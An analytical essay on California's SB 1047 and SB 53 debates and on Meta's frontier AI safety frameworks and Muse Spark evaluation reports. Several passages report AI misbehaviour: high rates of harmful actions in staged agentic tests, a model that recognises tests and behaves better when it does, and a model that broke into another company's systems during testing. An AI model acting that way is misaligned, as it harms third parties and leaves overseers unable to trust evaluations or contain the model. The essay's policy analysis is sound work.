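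Still, the critics were right that Meta would have been responsible for some changes made by strangers. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through so much fine-tuning. It noted that a model's behavior can begin to change after about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of fine-tuning, whereas leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards with far less fine-tuning than it would take to make them responsible for the model.

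Read literally, the final text's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which was probably a drafting mistake. But the bill still required the original developer to test for the effects of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards. This would have been a serious obstacle to releasing an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities.

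### Shutting down downloaded copies

Opponents said the bill required a "kill switch" that no open-source developer could provide. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear.

The early drafts were less clear than he suggested. The February definition covered all copies on computers in the custody of "a person", not specifically the developer. A later draft, which the Assembly committee reprinted with its changes, covered copies held by the developer or by anyone operating a large computing cluster, which could have included a downloaded model running in somebody else's data centre. That draft exempted some models released under a general licence, but the wording was very hard to follow.

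By August, Andreessen Horowitz's version of the complaint was much weaker. Ramaswamy noted that the definition then included derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but listed "a covered model" without that condition. However, the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were already exempt. The final text added the condition for covered models anyway. Cluster operators still had to be able to cut off very large customers, including those running open models, but this did not require anything of the model's developer.

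### Vague standards and the threat of prison

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, claimed in a letter signed by more than 130 founders that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this categorically false because perjury requires a deliberate lie, and he was right that an honest mistake would not qualify. Ramaswamy made a better objection, that officers would have to swear to very imprecise judgments about risk. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), possible misrepresentations of the bill influenced its final amendments.

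The complaint about vagueness had more substance. The summer draft defined "reasonable assurance" only as something less than certainty. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on guidance nobody had written yet. Under the final text, developers only had to consider such guidance. The final text also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts routinely apply in negligence cases. This was an improvement for developers because reasonable care depends on what a company does rather than on how its model turns out.

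But courts had never decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a comment on the academics' letter that companies would copy each other to be safe, and safety practices would stop improving. The bill's text gives his argument some support, because one of its four tests of reasonable care was how a developer's protocol compared with its rivals'. The others were the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it and how rigorously it investigated risks, so a company that invented better methods could also expect some credit.

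### Start-ups, universities and Llama 3.1

Wiener's reply on start-ups was that the bill did not cover them. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by then, shows how high the threshold was. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

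That is 38% of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill did not cover the model, regardless of its cost. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told TIME in June that the bill covered no existing system.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter listed Llama 3.1 405B among at least three models that exceeded "this threshold", meaning the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to people who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. Llama 3.1 405B was not a covered model, and Meta had not made it by fine-tuning one.

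Ramaswamy's argument about the future was stronger. He cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the compute used to train Meta's flagship model would pass 10^26 operations after about eight months. He also said that several of the firm's start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, but the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not a company's total funding. The bill would have affected only a few very well-funded start-ups.

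The bill might have helped some newcomers. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics complained that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. If the first company spends $120 million and prices then fall by 20%, the second company pays $96 million for the same training run, and the bill does not apply to it. This is a flaw in a cost threshold, but it favors later entrants, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill protected incumbents.

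Universities were even further from the threshold, but they use models that larger companies publish. Gonzalez, the letter's second signatory, feared that the bill would end the open development on which AI research depends, including research on safety. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported a similar worry, that liability might discourage Meta from releasing weights. This worry was the critics' best argument about start-ups and academics. For a clearly harmless model, the bill would have added testing and paperwork that a company spending $100 million could afford. But if the evidence was unclear, Meta's lawyers might well have advised against publishing, though nobody knows how often that would have happened.

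### The case for the bill

Professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders on 7 August in support of the bill. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and said that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. According to TIME, they argued that the bill applied only to the largest models, relied on companies' own risk assessments and mostly required what large developers had already promised to do voluntarily. They also considered European and Chinese rules more restrictive.

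Their description of the bill was largely accurate. Their claim that severe risks were "probable" rested more on their expertise than on evidence in the letter, and other experts, including LeCun, disagreed. Lessig's support is notable because he founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work, and has spent much of his career defending openness.

Opponents could ask why a law was necessary if companies had already made the same promises. Wiener answered that promises can change with a company's leadership and finances. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model in 2022 without the approval that safety procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill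 This AI Bill* (2024).

### Did the incumbents want it?

Most of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, which counts against the claim that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, and Microsoft also sent a critical letter. OpenAI opposed the bill in August and asked for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, according to a press release summarised by Longterm Wiki.

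Anthropic was the main exception. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division. He made many of them, and in August the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, also said California should probably pass it. Anthropic's request for a weaker regulator counts against reading this support as a sign that some incumbents saw an advantage in the bill, because a company trying to keep out rivals would normally want a stronger one.

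Stoica told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models anyway. The bill therefore cannot have caused their lead, though it might have brought it about sooner if it had become law.

### The veto and what came after

The reasons Newsom gave in his veto message differed in part from the opponents'. He objected that the bill selected models only by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a reason to regulate more models, which Andreessen Horowitz didn't want. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng instead quoted the governor's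 complaint that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Ng credited LeCun, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, among others, with helping to defeat it.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener used their work in a narrower bill, SB 53, which his office said turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2025 after adding mandatory audits. The legislature later removed the audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large frontier developers must now publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.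 The law does not prohibit the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown capability.

Some opponents of SB 1047 also objected to the later bill, SB 53. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz again suggested that state AI laws might unconstitutionally restrict interstate commerce. SB 53 had dropped most of what they disliked in SB 1047, so their remaining objection was largely to states regulating AI at all. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta was friendlier to it than to SB 1047, calling it a step towards balanced regulation while asking for improvements.

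Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have since put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers. Meta set up a PAC for California that August and another for state elections across the country in September, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favor lighter AI rules.

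## What does Meta require of itself before it releases a model?

Meta objected to the legal mandates in SB 1047, not to testing itself. In May 2024, a few weeks before Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener, the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary international pledge to set limits on severe risks. Meta (2025) carried out the pledge on 3 February 2025 with version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*. It replaced that version in April 2026 and was applying a newer framework by October.

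### From a feared outcome to a release decision

The 2025 framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes rather than a list of worrying abilities. Three concern hacking and fraud, and the other three chemical and biological weapons. Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning nobody could already cause it at the same scale and cost, or with the same skills, using existing tools and resources.

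For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker might cause it, and listed examples of the capabilities a model would need. One outcome is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. In its scenario, an AI breaks in, moves between machines and holds the company to ransom, and the attack costs far less than criminals charge for the same service. The capability Meta lists for this scenario is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

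Meta first tests an early version of the model for these capabilities. If they are too weak to matter, training continues. Otherwise Meta runs further tests, which may include uplift studies, and assigns one of three levels:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario. Meta can release it.
- High: the model gives significant uplift but cannot carry a scenario through. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
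- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.

"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test because it means the scenario would not occur without this particular model. "Significant uplift" only means that the model significantly improves performance on key tasks. Meta set no numerical threshold for significant uplift, and admitted in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide one. Senior managers would decide, with advice from experts. In the earlier example, where the model added 10 points of uplift, plus or minus 19, they could have defended either a moderate or a high rating.

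### The critics of version 1.1

Critics objected that the framework covered only misuse. It listed no outcome in which an AI escapes its operators' control, and it mentioned deception only as something that might distort test results.

They also thought Meta could easily avoid the stop condition. If a model reached the critical risk level, Meta would look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework, test the model again and possibly lower its risk level to high. This is logical, since a missing step can prevent an attack, but it lets the company change the test after seeing the result. Meta could also avoid the critical level by proposing a more restricted deployment in which it could mitigate the risk.

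The baseline was a more serious weakness. If a rival's model already enabled a scenario, Meta's model would not enable it uniquely, and the outcome might no longer count as net new. The control group in Meta's uplift studies could also use existing AI models. Including a rival's model in the baseline makes some sense if the rival has published its weights, but version 1.1 also included models that rivals kept behind filters and monitoring.

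### What changed in version 2

Version 2 of Meta's rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". That description is mostly right, but two of the changes make the rules less rigorous.

| Rule | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) | Effect |
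|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
| Risks | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control added | Tighter |
| Main test | "Uniquely enable" or "significant uplift" | "Substantially contribute" in most places | Tighter |
| "Net new" baseline | Existing tools and resources | The same, but without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
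| High level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser |
| Critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, so Meta can no longer excuse a model because an attacker could have used something else just as well. But "uniquely enable" still appears in one part of the critical level, which covers deployments whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. The definition of an uplift study also still lets the control group use existing AI models, although the net new criterion now excludes them. Meta could therefore recognise an outcome as new but still measure a model's contribution to it against a baseline that includes existing AI models, which could make the contribution look smaller.

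The looser rules changed less than their labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta already had to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk, the level at which it could release models, and could resume development after a critical finding once it had adequate mitigations. But it had to stop development first, whereas under version 2 it can continue without a break if it has validated its safeguards in time. Version 2 also replaces the rule limiting access to a few experts with "heightened access controls", which could be about as strict or much less so.

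California's SB 53 gave Meta some legal reason to write a fuller document, because Meta could now be fined for breaking its own published rules. The law does not stop Meta from changing those rules.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Under the cybersecurity rules in version 2, a model first attempts simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has finished harder tests. Once a model reaches that threshold, missing evidence counts against release, as it would under a proof-of-safety requirement.

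The harder tests reverse the burden of proof again. A model receives a final rating of high only if it demonstrates a dangerous capability, such as completing a whole attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm, or exploiting a critical flaw in popular software. For loss of control, however, it is sometimes enough that Meta cannot rule out a model's ability to evade monitoring.

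Once a model is rated high, Meta has to show that its safeguards work. For biology, one illustrative standard is that the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use adversarial attacks to get around the refusals, so a model could meet the standard even if 60% of those attacks succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a residual risk of "moderate or lower", though Meta says it may raise the standard for more dangerous models.

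With these numbers, Meta has written some of the standards that Sherman complained in 2024 did not exist. But Meta also assesses its own models. Its chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, assign the risk level and approve deployment. Outside experts take part "where appropriate" but cannot block a release, and Meta has no equivalent of SB 1047's independent auditor.

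### The Muse Spark reports

The framework's first big test was Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026, one day after the framework's date. Fortune (2026) noted that, unlike Meta's earlier models, it came without downloadable weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* followed on 28 April. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covered the updated model in July, when Meta also began selling access through an API.

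| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Tasks on flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Complex attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0% | 0.5% |
| Safe responses on biological weapons (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Chemical and biological risk before mitigation | High | High |
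| Cyber risk before mitigation | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk because it knew much more biology than human experts and was much better at troubleshooting laboratory work, and because it did well on tasks closer to making and using a weapon. The April report compares it with three unnamed open-weight models on those tasks. One of them beat Muse Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and matched its 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. Under version 2, Meta treated the model as dangerous and added safeguards. The new wording probably affected that decision, because under version 1.1 Meta could have argued that much of this help was already available.

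Meta was also cautious in its July cyber rating, declining to rule out the high level even though Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly on hard tests. The model had almost mastered the puzzles, but it nearly always failed at complex attacks and succeeded on only 0.8% of ExploitGym, compared with 14.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The loss-of-control results are less reassuring. The Agentic Misalignment test measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged situations. The April model did so 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Version 2 gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum. Meta published that limit on the day it launched the April model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the score. The rate had fallen to 1.1% by July, which suggests that a much stricter limit was achievable.

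Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it. In Meta's own checks, the model suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Meta deserves credit for publishing this, but the finding makes the good results on public alignment tests harder to trust.

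Both reports conclude that safeguards reduced every risk to moderate or lower. The safeguards included refusals, measures to deter persistent abusers, and monitoring of users' behavior over time. All of them except the refusals Meta trained into the model work only while the company runs the service. In the April report, Meta says it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. That assumption was reasonable for a closed model, but without such testing the report cannot justify releasing a model's weights.

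### Opening the weights

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model of about 30 billion parameters. Its model card, as copied in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. If a model is at that level before any mitigation, removing its safeguards does little harm, but a model that reaches it only through refusal training is much riskier to publish.

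That distinction became important on 15 October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, which is Muse Spark 1.2 with open weights, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Version 1.1 had reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before mitigation, and Meta had not ruled out that level for cyber risk. Unless Meta removed the relevant abilities or they were weaker in version 1.2, the case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards that still work when other people control the weights.

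Under version 2 of the framework, before an open release Meta should assume that attackers can train the model further, and should itself train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. This is a fairly demanding standard, and SB 1047 would have required broadly similar tests.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives three reasons for thinking the release is safe. The model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, tests showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and it met the release thresholds of the newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

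The extra training is the weakest of these reasons, because fine-tuning can undo it. On the day of the release, Meta supplied software for fine-tuning the model and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behavior the user wants. Researchers and businesses need these tools, but someone trying to remove the model's refusals would need them too. The announcement contains no figures on how well the safeguards work after fine-tuning. Outsiders would learn more from such figures than from the claim that the model met Meta's thresholds.

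Muse Spark Open was available for download before Meta had published the full report. Others now host copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, so Meta cannot recall the model if the report reveals a problem. Meta advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Someone who runs it that way does not need a hosting company, which might have noticed misuse.

Meta kept its strongest models closed. Three days earlier it had introduced the Muse Wonder series, which it offers through its own API and coding service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired as chief AI officer in 2025, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). This is close to the staged approach that some researchers recommend. It fits less well with Zuckerberg's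 argument that safety comes from a balance of power, because Meta keeps control of the most capable system.

### A breach during testing, and the board

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported. The framework mainly covers what happens after a release, and a release decision would not have prevented the break-in. In Version 2, Meta does promise to assess internal use regularly and to update its report if a model is involved in a major incident. But it lists failure to contain an AI among the "emerging" risks, for which it has not set a threshold.

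Better testing can make such accidents more dangerous. To measure a model's full capabilities, Meta may test a version without refusals, and it gives agents good tools and ample computing power. This is the right way to avoid underestimating a model, but it requires a test environment that the model cannot leave.

The same month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's board would approve the criteria for open releases. In version 2, the board had only general oversight of products and compliance. Its new role makes it harder for the AI division to relax the criteria alone, but approving the criteria does not mean approving each model. The board is also not very independent, since Zuckerberg chairs it and controls most of the shareholder votes.

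### The EU code that Meta declined to sign

Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing would have meant accepting more outside scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

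For the most capable models, companies that follow the code must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release. In many cases they must also use independent evaluators, whereas the Act allows internal testing, so Kaplan's complaint had some basis. By April 2026, Meta had voluntarily adopted several similar practices, including model reports and tests for loss of control. But it had not accepted an obligation to show its evidence to an outside body before releasing a model.

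The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code, and publishing weights provides only limited relief. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that many, though it was well below SB 1047's threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would exceed the Act's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training.

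Muse Spark Open may not qualify as open source. The Commission's guidelines require an open-source licence to let people use, modify and share a model without payment or significant restrictions. Meta's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others must pay.
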